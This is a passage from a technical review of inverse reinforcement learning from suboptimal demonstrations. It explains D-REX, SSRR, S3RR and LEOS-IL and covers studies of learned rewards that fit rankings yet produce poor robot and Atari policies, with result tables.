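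If the estimate can be wrong by 0.7 instead of 0.5, the errors add up to 240 and the theorem still applies, but it guarantees only 0.6 metres per second. This is faster than the average demonstration at 0.5, but the policy could still be slower than the brisk walk at 0.8. Guaranteeing an improvement on the best demonstration would require replacing J(D) with that demonstration's return. If the estimate can be wrong by 0.8, the errors add up to 260 and the theorem gives no guarantee.

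A user cannot check the condition in practice. Computing ε(s) requires the true reward, which the method is designed to avoid specifying, and computing ε_Φ requires the optimal policy's feature counts. The demonstrator's shortfall is unknown for the same reasons. The theorem therefore explains why extrapolation can work, but a user can't apply it to verify a particular learned reward.

The largest error also covers states that no demonstration reached. In principle, the proof needs to limit errors only in states that the optimal or the learned policy visits, but a policy that greatly outperforms the demonstrator is likely to visit unfamiliar states. If the robot's speed estimate is accurate for walking but poor for running, whether the guarantee holds depends on the error at running speeds, which the demonstrations don't include.

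### How comparisons rule out rewards

Brown and colleagues argue that rankings reduce the reward error by excluding rewards that ordinary inverse reinforcement learning would accept. Their Proposition 1 uses an agent that chooses once among three actions, each leading to a different final state. For example, the states could be a goal, an empty room and a dangerous staircase, with true rewards of 1, 0 and −100. An expert always chooses the goal. A learned reward of 1, 0 and 0 explains this choice perfectly, but if the goal later becomes unreachable, a learner with this reward has no reason to prefer the empty room to the staircase.

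Ranking the three outcomes rules out that reward, because the staircase must now score below the empty room. The ranking does not determine how far below, so rewards of 1, 0 and −0.001 would also satisfy it.

Proposition 2 makes a more general comparison. If one trajectory ranks above another, the reward weights w must satisfy w·(Φ_better − Φ_worse) ≥ 0. Suppose the features are metres travelled and number of falls, and a run of 8 metres with 2 falls ranks above a run of 5 metres with 1 fall. Then 3w₁ + w₂ ≥ 0, so if the weight on metres is 1, the penalty per fall can be at most 3. Each constraint rules out half of the possible weight vectors, leaving a half-space. Brown and colleagues define reward ambiguity as the volume of the set of weight vectors that satisfy all the constraints.

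Knowing that a policy is optimal gives one constraint on the reward for every other policy, namely that the optimal policy is at least as good. A total ranking of all policies includes these constraints and adds more among the remaining policies, so it leaves the same ambiguity about the reward or less. D-REX ranks only the noisy runs of one clone. This ranking is far from total and usually includes no optimal policy, so Proposition 2 does not show that D-REX leaves less ambiguity than an expert's demonstrations would.

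Corollary 1 estimates how quickly comparisons reduce ambiguity. It assumes that the half-spaces are random and that each one eliminates, on average, half of the wrong rewards that remain. After k comparisons, a fraction 1/2^k is left, so eliminating x% of the wrong rewards takes

k = log₂(1/(1 − x/100)).

For a 99% reduction, k = log₂ 100 ≈ 6.64, so seven comparisons are enough.

The halving assumption is too optimistic when there are few features. With two features, if a weight vector is θ degrees from the true one, a random comparison that agrees with the true reward has probability θ/180 of ruling it out. A wrong reward 18 degrees away therefore has a 90% chance of surviving one comparison and a 48% chance of surviving seven. Averaged over all directions, the fraction of weight vectors left after k comparisons is 1/(k + 1), so seven comparisons leave 12.5%, and reaching 1% takes 99.

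With many features, most weight vectors are nearly perpendicular to the true one, and halving is a reasonable approximation. But volume is then a poor measure of how different the remaining rewards are. For example, the reward network for Atari had 64 units in its last hidden layer. Seven comparisons leave at least 57 independent directions in which the 64 weights on those units can change without affecting any of the seven predicted differences in return.

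Noise does not supply random half-spaces in any case, because all the runs come from mixtures of the same two policies. Suppose the feature counts at noise level η lay exactly on the line between the clone's and the random policy's:

Φ_η = (1 − η)Φ_clone + ηΦ_random.

The difference in feature counts between any two levels would then be a positive multiple of Φ_clone − Φ_random, so every comparison would impose the same constraint. An Atari schedule with five levels and 20 runs per level yields 4,000 ordered pairs, but in this extreme case they would provide no more information than one pair. Real feature counts need not lie on a line, and individual runs vary, so the comparisons do differ, but nothing makes their directions random. Brown and colleagues acknowledge that sampling random constraints on the true reward is infeasible, and they offer noise injection as a heuristic for producing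 varied comparisons.

### What imperfect demonstrators can add

Other work examines which kinds of poor behaviour narrow the set of possible rewards. In *Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Experts*, Poiani, Curti and colleagues (2024) assume that the learner observes an optimal expert and some weaker ones, and knows an upper limit on how far each weaker expert falls short of the optimal one. In their simplest example, the optimal expert takes action A₁ and a weaker expert takes A₂, so r(A₁) must be at least r(A₂). If the weaker expert's shortfall is at most ξ, then r(A₁) − r(A₂) is also at most ξ, a bound that a ranking alone would not give.

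A weaker expert does not narrow the set of possible rewards if it behaves exactly like the optimal expert, or if the limit on how much worse it performs is so loose that every reward satisfies it. Poiani and colleagues find that the set shrinks most when the weaker expert acts differently from the optimal one but performs almost as well. Noisy clones fit this description poorly, because the noise that makes them act differently also makes them perform worse.

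Kim and colleagues' method doesn't need an optimal expert. It keeps only the rewards that fit every demonstrator's stated limit on how suboptimal it is. If the stated limits are correct, adding a demonstrator can only shrink the set of remaining rewards. Their rewards are non-negative and add up to 1 over all state-action pairs. Under this assumption, the set is certain to shrink if the new demonstrator's limit is smaller than the share of time it spends in pairs that no earlier demonstrator visited, divided by the number of pairs already visited. For example, if earlier demonstrators visited 50 pairs and the new one spends 20% of its time elsewhere, a limit below 0.2/50 = 0.004 guarantees that the set shrinks. New behaviour is therefore informative when it comes with a tight limit on how suboptimal it is, which D-REX doesn't have for its noisy runs.

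Kim and colleagues also prove that a learner can recover the right set of rewards even if no demonstrator is close to optimal, provided that every seriously wrong reward conflicts with at least one demonstrator's limit and those limits are nearly exact. They tested the idea on a 20-by-20 grid with 20 portals, where each demonstrator knew how to use only one portal. They measured how far the truly optimal policy fell short of the best possible score under the learned reward. This shortfall dropped from 0.389 with one demonstrator to 0.043 with all 20. With a maximum-entropy method, it dropped only from 0.564 to 0.550.

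They found a similar pattern when they fine-tuned a small language model on arithmetic problems that required calls to five tools. Each demonstrator could use one tool correctly. The model scored the correct response above a nearly correct one in 63.7% of cases with one demonstrator and in 75.2% with five. A constant score would have given 50%.

These experiments do not compare the method with D-REX. Kim and colleagues left the ranking method out of the grid test, saying that it did worse than both other methods there and needs a strict order of demonstrators. Their detailed evidence against ranking is the constructed example of failure mentioned under T-REX. It has three actions with true rewards of 1, 0 and 0. One demonstrator always takes the best action, and another always takes the worst. Two mediocre ones nearly always take the middle action but take the best one, say, 2% of the time.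 The comparisons place the first demonstrator and both mediocre ones above the worst demonstrator. In two of the three comparisons, the higher-ranked demonstrator mostly takes the middle action, so the ranking loss gives that action all the reward and the best action none.

This example leaves out the comparisons between the best demonstrator and the mediocre ones. If both are added, the same loss gives all the reward to the best action. T-REX and D-REX normally draw comparisons from the whole ranking, so the example shows a problem with incomplete comparisons more than with rankings themselves. Kim and colleagues' method avoids the error but needs a valid limit for each demonstrator. They suggest tuning the limits when nobody knows them.

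### Results on robots and Atari games

Brown and colleagues generated the demonstrations for D-REX with PPO agents they had partly trained on the true reward. The table gives true returns, averaged over 20 runs of the best of three seeds. For the games, the last column shows a simple alternative, an agent that received a reward of 1 for every step it survived.

| Task | Average demonstration | Best demonstration | D-REX | Reward for survival |
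|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 187.7 | 187.7 | 972.9 | – |
| Hopper | 1,029.1 | 1,167.9 | 2,072.0 | – |
| Beam Rider | 1,524 | 2,216 | 7,220 | 5,583.5 |
| Breakout | 34.5 | 59 | 94.7 | 68.85 |
| Enduro | 85.5 | 134 | 247.9 | 0 |
| Pong | 3.7 | 14 | −9.5 | −5.3 |
| Q\*bert | 770 | 850 | 22,543.8 | 17,073.75 |
| Seaquest | 524 | 720 | 801 | 1 |
| Space Invaders | 538.5 | 930 | 1,122.5 | 624 |

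D-REX beat the best demonstration in eight of the nine tasks. The most striking result was on HalfCheetah, where its return was more than five times the demonstrator's, with a standard deviation of only 96.1. The clone averaged a return of −115.9, far below the demonstration it copied. A poor copy can therefore still produce a useful ranking, as long as it performs worse as more noise is added.

The Hopper result is much less reliable. Its standard deviation was 1,574.2, so a run one standard deviation below the average would have a return of about 498, less than half that of the best demonstration. GAIL did better on this robot, with an average of 2,700.2 and a standard deviation of 692.3.

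The policies for most games were more consistent. In five of the seven, even the worst run scored higher than the best demonstration. In Breakout, for instance, the worst run scored 62 and the best demonstration scored 59. Brown and colleagues call such policies safer than the demonstrator, but they mean only that the lowest scores are higher. They did not measure a separate safety cost.

D-REX's reported improvement over the best demonstration averages 39% across the Atari games, excluding Q\*bert. The gains range from 11% in Seaquest to 226% in Beam Rider, but there is a large loss in Pong. The average includes the Pong loss, even though percentages mean little for that game because its scores can be negative.

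The survival reward tests whether D-REX learned anything beyond staying alive. This is a concern because D-REX uses the same logistic function as T-REX, so every step earns some reward. Survival alone was enough to beat the best demonstration in Beam Rider, Breakout and Q\*bert, so beating the demonstrator in those games is weak evidence that the reward reflects the demonstrator's aims, although D-REX scored higher than the survival agent in all three. Enduro and Seaquest provide better evidence because an agent can prolong both games indefinitely by doing nothing. The survival agent scored 0 in Enduro and 1 in Seaquest, while D-REX scored 247.9 and 801. The learned reward in Seaquest also fell sharply just before a collision with an enemy, which is a useful warning for a player and is unrelated to the length of the game.

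Brown and colleagues attribute the high score in Q\*bert to the loophole already mentioned, but don't say what it is. Other algorithms have found bugs in the same game. Chrabaszcz, Loshchilov and Hutter (2018), in *Back to Basics*, trained policies by making random changes to a network's weights and averaging the best versions. Their best Q\*bert policy averaged 263,242 points, with a standard deviation of 433,050, while the policies from two other training runs averaged 16,673.3 and 5,136.7. Scores in this game can therefore be very high for reasons unrelated to skilled play. The D-REX reward for Q\*bert was also hard to interpret, because maps of the image regions that affected it highlighted different stairs with no clear meaning.

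In Pong, the demonstrator and the clone, which D-REX used only to produce the ranking, both won on average, but the final D-REX policy lost by 9.5 points. The survival agent lost by 5.3, so the learned reward was worse than one that did not depend on the game at all. Brown and colleagues do not explain the failure. The logistic function may have contributed, since it rewards long games here as it did with T-REX. The reward maps for D-REX also show that the predicted reward depended on the ball and paddles, but partly on visual artefacts outside the playing field too.

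## Measuring how performance falls with noise (SSRR and later methods)

D-REX's noise-based ranking can be wrong, as the stuck clone in Breakout showed. Even a correct ranking doesn't show how fast performance falls as noise increases. Suppose the clone of the legged robot walks at 0.5 metres per second without noise, 0.44 with 20% random actions, 0.25 with 30% and 0.06 with 40%. Most of the loss comes between 20% and 40%, but the ranking records only that each speed is lower than the one before.

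Chen, Paleja and Gombolay (2020), in *Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration via Self-Supervised Reward Regression*, try to recover this information. Their method, SSRR, estimates a curve of performance against noise and fits the reward to that curve instead of to a ranking.

### The noise-performance curve

Chen and colleagues begin with a theorem about D-REX's loss. Take three runs with increasing noise and predicted returns r₁, r₂ and r₃, and hold r₁ and r₃ fixed. Minimising the loss over r₂ then means maximising

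σ(r₁ − r₂) · σ(r₂ − r₃),

which is largest when the two gaps are equal, at r₂ = (r₁ + r₃)/2. The noise levels do not appear in this result. If the outer runs have 0% and 100% noise, the loss favours the same middle return whether the middle run has 50% noise or 1%.

The 1% example overstates the problem. In the theorem, r₂ can take any value, but a reward network scores states, and a run with 1% noise visits nearly the same states as a run with none, so their predicted returns will tend to be close. D-REX's robot experiments also excluded pairs with similar noise levels, so these two runs would never have been compared. The objection is stronger for widely spaced noise levels, because performance may fall sharply or hardly change between them.

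To see what real curves look like, Chen and colleagues trained agents to convergence on five Atari games and five simulated robot tasks, then measured their true returns as noise increased. The curves were S-shaped, and a sigmoid with four parameters described them well:

σ(η) = c / (1 + exp(−k(η − x₀))) + y₀.

Here η is the noise level, c the height of the drop, x₀ its midpoint, k its steepness and y₀ a vertical offset. The legged robot's speeds above follow this curve with c = 0.5, x₀ = 0.3, k = −20 and y₀ = 0. On average the sigmoid explained 99.6% of the variation in return, compared with 81.2% under the assumption that Chen and colleagues attribute to D-REX. The Atari evidence is weak because each game had only five noise levels, and a four-parameter curve can pass close to almost any five steadily falling points. The agents were also fully trained, whereas SSRR has to start from a poor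 demonstrator.

### From a fitted curve to a reward

SSRR has no access to the true return, so it needs a substitute to plot against noise. It gets one from adversarial inverse reinforcement learning (AIRL), which trains a policy to fool a classifier, as GAIL does, but gives the classifier a form that contains a reward f(s, a):

D(s, a) = exp f(s, a) / (exp f(s, a) + π(a|s)).

SSRR first uses AIRL to learn an initial reward and an initial policy from the poor demonstrations. AIRL training raises f for state-action pairs from the demonstrations and lowers it for pairs from the policy π. SSRR then runs the initial policy at many noise levels and adds up the initial reward along each run.

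The second phase fits the sigmoid to these totals, which smooths out much of the error in the initial reward. In the third phase, SSRR trains a new reward network R_θ so that its total along each run matches the fitted value for that run's noise level:

L(θ) = E[(Σ R_θ(s_t, a_t) − σ(η))²].

The target for a clip is the run's fitted value multiplied by the fraction of the run that the clip covers. Reinforcement learning then trains the final policy on R_θ. Unlike comparisons, the regression sets the reward's scale and offset, but it takes both from AIRL's reward, whose zero point is arbitrary.

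AIRL's reward is least reliable in the states that very noisy runs reach, where SSRR relies on it most, because the classifier is trained only on the demonstrations and the current policy's runs. Noisy-AIRL, which Chen and colleagues introduce in the same paper, adds noise to some of the policy's runs during AIRL training. To correct for the changed policy, it weights each noisy action by π(a|s)/π_η(a|s), its probability without noise divided by its probability with noise. The training noise reached only 25%, but the curve extends to 100%, so most of the curve still depends on the classifier's scores for behaviour it wasn't trained on.

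### Results against D-REX

Chen and colleagues compared the two methods on three robots. They measured the correlation between predicted and true returns on the noisy runs and on unseen runs of widely varying quality. To separate the effect of the loss from that of the data, they trained both methods on noisy runs from a behavioural clone, from AIRL and from Noisy-AIRL. The table omits the plain AIRL results.

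| Robot | SSRR, Noisy-AIRL runs | D-REX, Noisy-AIRL runs | SSRR, cloned runs | D-REX, cloned runs |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| HalfCheetah | 0.941 | 0.860 | 0.883 | 0.845 |
| Hopper | 0.940 | 0.880 | −0.050 | −0.023 |
| Ant | 0.970 | 0.199 | 0.649 | 0.621 |

On Hopper, nearly all of the improvement comes from better runs. Replacing D-REX's cloned runs with Noisy-AIRL runs raises its correlation from −0.023 to 0.880, and SSRR's regression adds only 0.06. On Ant, the regression matters far more because D-REX does worse with Noisy-AIRL runs than with cloned ones.

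In their Hopper and Ant tests, Chen and colleagues switched off the simulators' usual rule that a run ends when the robot falls. Under that rule, return depends almost entirely on the length of the run, so a bad reward could look good. For example, a constant reward of 1 per step would correlate nearly perfectly with the true reward.

SSRR also produced better final policies than D-REX. It reached returns of 2,853 on HalfCheetah, 3,298 on Hopper and 3,944 on Ant, compared with 1,619, 1,574 and 2,185 for D-REX. The best demonstrations scored 1,085, 1,253 and 1,202. For both methods, however, Chen and colleagues trained the policy on whichever of five learned rewards correlated best with the true reward. Cui, Liu and colleagues (2021) object in *Aux-AIRL* that nobody could make this choice in a real task.

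SSRR had a smaller advantage over D-REX in later experiments. Li, Pan and colleagues (2023) averaged each method's results over three seeds in *Distance-rank Aware Sequential Reward Learning for Inverse Reinforcement Learning with Sub-optimal Demonstrations*. SSRR scored 1,991 on HalfCheetah and 1,477 on Hopper, against 1,724 and 1,316 for D-REX. They trained the policies with a different algorithm, PPO, which may partly explain the smaller advantage. They could not get meaningful results from SSRR on Atari, and suspect that AIRL is the cause.

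Chen and colleagues also taught a robot arm a topspin stroke in table tennis from five weak demonstrations, which they gave by guiding the arm by hand. On average, the learned stroke returned the ball 32% faster than the demonstrations did, and the ball dropped more sharply, which indicates more spin. These averages cover only successful strokes. The learned policy succeeded 75% of the time, compared with 20% for the AIRL policy. All five demonstrations had cleared the net.

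### What the curve inherits from AIRL

AIRL's reward measures resemblance to the demonstrations, and random actions reduce that resemblance, so the estimated curve will tend to fall even if true performance rises. If the legged robot's demonstrator often stopped completely, some noise might get the clone moving again, but AIRL could still score the result lower because the demonstrator never moved that way. The sigmoid could not show the improvement anyway, because it can only rise throughout or fall throughout. Fitting the curve is therefore a poor check on D-REX's assumption that more noise means worse performance.

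To test how much the initial reward contributes, Cui and colleagues skipped the sigmoid and regressed directly on AIRL's totals. The resulting HalfCheetah policies had returns between −334 and −248, and the Hopper policies scored about 1,020, below the demonstrations' average of 1,130. They then replaced the sigmoid with lines, quadratics and exponentials. On Hopper the line and the exponential averaged 2,447 and 2,529, while the sigmoid averaged 1,917. On HalfCheetah the sigmoid had the highest average, 1,149, but its three runs (1,727, 2,419 and −699) varied too much for the ranking to mean much.

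Cui and colleagues next tried hand-picked curves that did not use AIRL's reward. Each curve started at 1 and fell to about 0 at full noise. At 50% noise, the line was at 0.5, the quadratic at 0.25, the sigmoid at 0.15 and the exponential at 0.08. On HalfCheetah, all four did better than their fitted counterparts. The line did best, with an average return of 4,947, compared with 821 for the fitted line. Cui and colleagues conclude that the exact curve matters little, and suggest that SSRR works because it makes the reward fall as noise increases, which is also D-REX's assumption. They point out that both tasks amount to running faster, so the conclusion may not hold for tasks with other aims.

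Their own method, Aux-AIRL, replaces the curve with an added term in AIRL's training that keeps the predicted value of noisier behaviour below that of less noisy behaviour. It scored 2,192 on HalfCheetah and 1,454 on Hopper, compared with 1,873 and 1,189 for plain AIRL.

The spacing between noise levels can still help. Li and colleagues kept D-REX's ranking loss but added a term that gives runs similar internal representations if their noise levels are close and different ones if they are far apart. The term raised the average return from 1,898 to 4,956 on HalfCheetah and from 1,421 to 2,073 on Hopper. Li and colleagues assume that the gap in return is proportional to the gap in noise, which is inconsistent with the S-shaped curves. They support this assumption with a theorem, but it only limits how large the gap in return can be, so two very different policies could still have equal returns.

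In *SPLASH!*, Crowley, Serlin and colleagues (2025) reject the fitted curve because AIRL takes a lot of computation to train and a curve chosen by the user may bias the estimated returns. They return to ranking runs by noise, but check the rankings against each run's outcome. In their capture-the-flag game for autonomous boats, they discard any pair in which the supposedly better run has a lower score or a worse result. This removes some wrong comparisons, but someone must define the score and what counts as success.

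### Systematically worse policies (S3RR)

Chen, Paleja and Gombolay, who developed SSRR, later raised two objections to random noise in *Towards Sample-efficient Apprenticeship Learning from Suboptimal Demonstration* (2021). First, noise does little harm unless it comes at an important moment. If a robot idles for two seconds, random actions in that time hardly matter. Second, noise rarely produces behaviour much worse than random. A HalfCheetah that acts at random stays roughly where it is, so noisy runs may never include running backwards, which earns much less reward.

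S3RR, an alternative to SSRR, trains a separate AIRL policy for each level of quality and deliberately weakens some of them. One version gives AIRL ten, six, three or one demonstrations. Another reduces the networks from five layers to one. A third applies increasingly heavy penalties to large network weights, which pushes many of them towards zero. S3RR then fits the curve and the reward as SSRR does, but uses how much each policy was weakened in place of the noise level.

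| Method | HalfCheetah correlation | HalfCheetah return | Ant correlation | Ant return |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fewer demonstrations | 0.936 | 573 | 0.941 | 956 |
| Smaller networks | 0.977 | 4,968 | 0.816 | 944 |
| Heavier weight penalty | 0.996 | 8,022 | 0.741 | 952 |
| SSRR with Noisy-AIRL | 0.941 | 2,853 | 0.970 | 3,944 |

The weight penalty produced the best HalfCheetah policy, with a return 6.4 times that of the best demonstration. Chen and colleagues describe it as 415% better than SSRR, but they got that figure by subtracting one percentage from another. The return is about 2.8 times SSRR's. This comparison is only rough, because the SSRR returns match those in the 2020 paper, which used demonstrations with different scores.

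On Ant, all three versions scored below the average demonstration's 1,298, even when the correlation was high. With fewer demonstrations, the correlation on Ant was 0.941, the same as SSRR's on HalfCheetah, where the policy more than doubled its demonstration's return.

Performance doesn't always fall as the handicap grows, either. Chen and colleagues found that AIRL policies performed well with weight penalties of 1 and 100 but acted randomly with a penalty of 10. S3RR labels the policy with a penalty of 100 as the worst, so its ranking was wrong.

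### Inferring expertise from mixed demonstrations

If the available demonstrations already vary in quality, there may be no need to create bad behaviour. *Imitating the Imperfect* (Pan, Lu and colleagues, 2026) studies data from several demonstrators of unknown skill. Its method, LEOS-IL, models each demonstrator's data as a mixture of state-action pairs from an optimal policy and a single suboptimal one. The two policies are the same for all demonstrators, who differ only in the proportion of pairs that come from the optimal policy, called the expertise level.

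Because of this difference, the identity of the person who supplied a pair is evidence of whether the pair is optimal. Suppose two people contribute equal amounts of data, with expertise levels of 0.9 and 0.1. A pair that only the optimal policy produces then has a 90% chance of coming from the first person, while a pair that only the suboptimal policy produces has a 10% chance. A classifier that learns to guess who supplied each pair therefore learns which pairs are probably optimal. If the expertise levels are known, a formula converts the probability that the first person supplied a pair into the probability that the pair is optimal.

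LEOS-IL isn't given the expertise levels, so it starts from random estimates. It trains the classifier with these estimates, labels every pair with a probability above 0.5 as optimal, and takes each demonstrator's share of optimal pairs as the new estimate of expertise. It repeats these steps, and starts again with new random estimates if the estimates end up nearly identical. The procedure can also reverse the labels and treat the suboptimal policy as the optimal one, so an expert checks a few pairs (five in the main experiments).

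In a second stage, LEOS-IL trains a policy by reinforcement learning with the reward −log(1 − f), where f is the estimated probability that a pair is optimal. It keeps updating f during this training. For each update, it uses the agent's behaviour as examples of suboptimal behaviour and reselects the fraction k of the demonstration data with the highest f as examples of optimal behaviour.

Pan and colleagues tested LEOS-IL on four simulated robots, with six demonstrators per robot. They built the data by mixing pairs from a fully trained agent and an early version of it. With expertise levels from 0.1 to 0.9, LEOS-IL scored 6,085 on Ant, while the best competing method without access to quality labels scored 1,744. With levels from 0.05 to 0.15, LEOS-IL scored 5,932 and the best competitor scored 1,473. GAIL trained only on the optimal pairs scored 5,660 and 5,542 in the two settings, respectively.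 The competitors did not include D-REX or SSRR.

These results show that LEOS-IL can find good behaviour in mostly poor data, but they don't show that it can outperform every demonstration. It scored below the fully trained agent on all four robots. That agent scored 6,766 on Ant and 15,948 on HalfCheetah, where LEOS-IL's best score was 8,751.

The results with low expertise also depend on information that a user may not have. Pan and colleagues set k to the true share of optimal data, 0.1. On Ant, the method's first stage overestimated this share as about 0.2 on average. When they set k to 0.2, the return dropped from 5,932 to 1,757, so a user who relied on this estimate would have lost most of the benefit. Setting k too low, at 0.05, reduced the return only slightly, to 5,888.

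Pan and colleagues prove that maximising the reward recovers the optimal policy under two strong conditions. First, no policy available to the learner can gain by concentrating on a few highly rewarded state-action pairs. Second, every available policy must stay within the pairs that the demonstrations cover, so the guarantee does not apply to a learner that can enter states no demonstrator visited.

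## Learned rewards that fit the rankings and still mislead

The obvious way to judge a learned reward without measuring the true return is to hold back some ranked pairs and count how many the reward orders correctly. T-REX's results in Pong and Hero suggest that a reward can fit a ranking and still produce poor behaviour, but several causes could explain those failures. *A Study of Causal Confusion in Preference-Based Reward Learning* (Tien, He and colleagues, 2022) examines possible causes separately. It uses the term "reward misidentification" for cases where a learned reward orders unseen pairs well but a policy trained on it behaves badly.

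### High accuracy and failed policies

Their tasks are simulations. In Reacher, a two-jointed arm moves its fingertip to a target. In Feeding, a robot brings food on a spoon to a patient's mouth, and in Itch Scratching it repeatedly scratches a spot on the patient's arm. In Lunar Lander, a spacecraft has to land gently.

Tien and colleagues produced their data much as D-REX does, but started from an expert policy instead of a poor clone. They replaced between 0% and 100% of the expert's actions with random ones, in steps of 20 percentage points, and labelled each pair of runs by which had the higher true return. Their three data sets contain every pair from 40, 120 and 324 runs, or 780, 7,140 and 52,326 comparisons. They fitted a reward network to each set with the Bradley-Terry formula, then trained a policy on that reward for a million steps. They used another 60 runs to make 1,770 test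 pairs.

The table gives the results for the largest data set, averaged over three seeds. Lunar Lander has no standard measure of success.

| Task | Accuracy on test pairs | True return, learned reward | True return, true reward | Success, learned reward | Success, true reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Reacher | 96.6% | −42.7 | −5.6 | 10.0% | 82.7% |
| Feeding | 97.6% | −27.4 | 128.9 | 60.3% | 99.0% |
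| Itch Scratching | 92.8% | −47.2 | 248.4 | 1.3% | 97.0% |
| Lunar Lander | 94.3% | −747.1 | 178.6 | – | – |

The ranked runs included the expert's own, so the policies didn't even have to outperform the demonstrations. Weak optimisation wasn't to blame either, because in all four tasks the bad policy scored higher on the learned reward than the policy trained on the true reward did. In Feeding, for example, the scores were 277.2 and 124.0.

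More data raised the success rate in Feeding from 5.7% with the smallest set to 60.3% with the largest. In Reacher, accuracy rose from 93.9% to 96.6%, but the true return fell from −13.3 to −42.7.

HalfCheetah was an exception. With 7,140 comparisons, the policy earned a true return of 2,968, compared with 3,447 for training on the true reward. With 52,326 comparisons it earned only 1,237, but the learned reward correctly scored the better policy higher, so Tien and colleagues attribute the low return to the policy training. They attribute the good reward to the simplicity of the task, because the true reward depends almost entirely on forward velocity, which the network receives as an input. That simplicity is a reason for caution about the successes of T-REX, D-REX and SSRR on the same robot.

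### Two features that separate too late

Suppose the legged robot's learned reward depends on two features, its forward speed v and its foot speed u, meaning how fast its feet sweep backwards. At walking pace the feet grip the floor, so u = v in all three demonstrations. Above 0.8 metres per second, the robot can either keep its grip and run, or let its feet slip and stay where it is. The learned reward per step is

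r = w·v + (1 − w)·u,

for some weight w between 0 and 1. The true reward has w = 1.

The shuffle, the slow walk and the brisk walk earn 0.2, 0.5 and 0.8 per step whatever w is. Every value of w therefore gives the same loss and orders every pair correctly, including pairs of new walks at up to 0.8 metres per second. If the two weights start equal, training keeps them equal because the features never differ in the data, so w ends up at 0.5.

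Now suppose the robot can run with v = u = 3, or slip in place with v = 0 and u = 8. At w = 0.5, the learned reward is 3 for running and 4 for slipping, so reinforcement learning will teach the robot to slip. Its true return will be zero, worse than the shuffle's. A thousand more ranked walks would leave w at 0.5, but a single comparison that ranked a slipping attempt below the shuffle would require 8(1 − w) < 0.2, which means w > 0.975. If the learned number were a safety cost, the same ambiguity could put the constraint boundary in the wrong place.

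Held-out accuracy cannot detect when a learned reward is too high in an unfamiliar state, because the test pairs come from the same source as the training pairs. Reinforcement learning then looks for the behaviour with the highest reward, so the error steers it toward that state. High accuracy on ranked data is therefore evidence that the reward is right only for behaviour similar to that data.

Learning failed in a similar way on Reacher. The task's true reward depends only on the fingertip's distance from the target and the size of the action. But the arm's angular velocity correlated slightly with reward in the ranked runs, and the network gave it a small positive weight. The policy learned to spin the arm very fast. A small weight is enough to cause this if the feature can grow far beyond its range in the data. In the example above, even a weight of 0.025 on foot speed would make slipping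 score higher than running if the feet could exceed 120 metres per second.

Tien and colleagues found that removing inputs unrelated to the true reward generally improved the policies. In another experiment, they fitted a linear reward to a few hand-picked features that matched the true reward. With 2,000 comparisons, the resulting policies succeeded in 99.7% of Feeding runs and 90.7% of Itch Scratching runs. Adding the raw observations gave the reward model strictly more information but made the policies worse. A designer who could pick these features would already know most of what the reward should contain, so the experiment does more to explain the problem than to solve it.

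In Feeding, removing irrelevant inputs did not help because the main error involved a relevant one. The true reward depends on the distance between spoon and mouth, so a correct learned reward would fall once the spoon passed the mouth. Instead, the learned reward kept rising as the spoon moved in one direction, which encouraged the robot to push into the patient's head, past it and behind it. Extending a trend beyond the demonstrations makes HalfCheetah run faster, but it is dangerous when an input's best value lies in the middle of its range.

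### Wrong labels and missing information

To study errors in the preferences, Tien and colleagues simulated four kinds of imperfect labeller. One chose at random according to the Bradley-Terry formula, one gave less weight to early rewards, one skipped pairs in which both runs were poor, and one reversed 10% of the labels.

Rewards learned from the random labeller and the skipping labeller had test accuracy at least as high as those learned from a perfect labeller, but they produced far worse policies. Some rewards with 99.5% validation accuracy also led to worse behaviour than rewards fitted to less data with 98.5%. The random labeller mislabelled less than 3% of the pairs, so very few errors were enough to make the policy much worse. The skipping labeller made no errors, which suggests that comparisons between two bad runs contain information needed to learn a good reward.

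Tien and colleagues looked for the cause with EPIC, a distance between two reward functions that ignores differences with no effect on which policy is best. The distance depends on the states used to compute it. In Feeding, over the states in the training data, the reward learned from the random labeller was closer to the true reward (0.136) than the reward learned from the perfect labeller (0.165). Over the states that the policies visited during reinforcement learning, the perfect labeller's reward was closer (0.130 against 0.164). The gaps are small, but they fit the explanation that noisy labels made the learned reward worse outside the training data.

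When the state of the food was hidden from the reward network in the Feeding task, the policy's success rate fell from 97.3% to 4.0%, and its true return fell from 126.1 to −120.8. The robot brought the spoon close to the mouth but spilled the food on the way. The task was still possible, since a policy trained on the true reward succeeded 99.0% of the time with the same information hidden. The comparisons depended on information missing from the reward network's inputs, and the network put too much weight on the inputs it did have, including a joint angle that has no effect on the true reward.

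This error was large even within the training data, where the EPIC distance from the true reward rose from 0.165 to 0.684. Noisy labels had caused no such rise. But a user could not compute either distance, because EPIC requires the true reward.

Reward learning failed on the Itch Scratching task even with perfect labels, all the relevant inputs and no irrelevant ones. A scratch counts only if the tool touches the right area, has moved far enough since its last contact and doesn't press too hard. The network received all of these quantities but did not learn how to combine them. Performance improved greatly once Tien and colleagues added an input indicating whether a scratch had just occurred.

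### Attempts at a remedy

The trouble may start when the policy leaves the ranked data, but penalizing policies for leaving made them worse in experiments by Tien and colleagues. They trained a classifier to distinguish the ranked data from the policy's behaviour, then subtracted a penalty based on its output from the learned reward. The policies apparently got worse because they could exploit errors in the classifier as well as in the learned reward. The classifier stayed fixed throughout, so one that keeps learning might do better.

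Tien and colleagues also tried adding comparisons during training, in a test they describe as preliminary. In each of 50 rounds, they recorded ten runs from the latest policy, compared them with one another and with the earlier runs, and updated the reward. The policies still performed poorly, even though the test error was very low. One comparison was enough to resolve the two-feature example, but a network with dozens of inputs has many more combinations of inputs that a policy can exploit.

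In *Exploring and Addressing Reward Confusion in Offline Preference Learning*, Chen, Toyer and Shkurti (2024) tried to make better use of a fixed collection of runs. They built six small grid-world tasks with deliberate false clues. In three of them, the agent carries a glass of water that ripples when it moves and settles when it stops. An expert stops only at the goal, so still water looks like a sign of success. In the other three, the goal usually has the same position or colour during training but not during testing. They limited low-return runs to at most 10% of the recorded runs, to imitate settings in which failures have serious consequences and are therefore rare.

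The IMPEC method keeps a sorted list of runs. It picks the new run whose place in the list would most reduce uncertainty about the reward network's weights, then queries the labeller until it can insert that run. Each insertion also shows how the run ranks against every other run on the list, since a run that beats the third-best also beats the tenth-best.

| Task | Ordinary preference learning | IMPEC | p-value |
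|---|---|---|---|
| Empty room | 12.90 | 18.13 | 0.10 |
| Moving obstacles | 7.17 | 11.78 | 0.09 |
| Lava | 8.70 | 17.65 | 0.08 |
| Lava, varying goal | 3.51 | 7.21 | 0.01 |
| Fetch a key | 10.60 | 11.52 | 0.26 |
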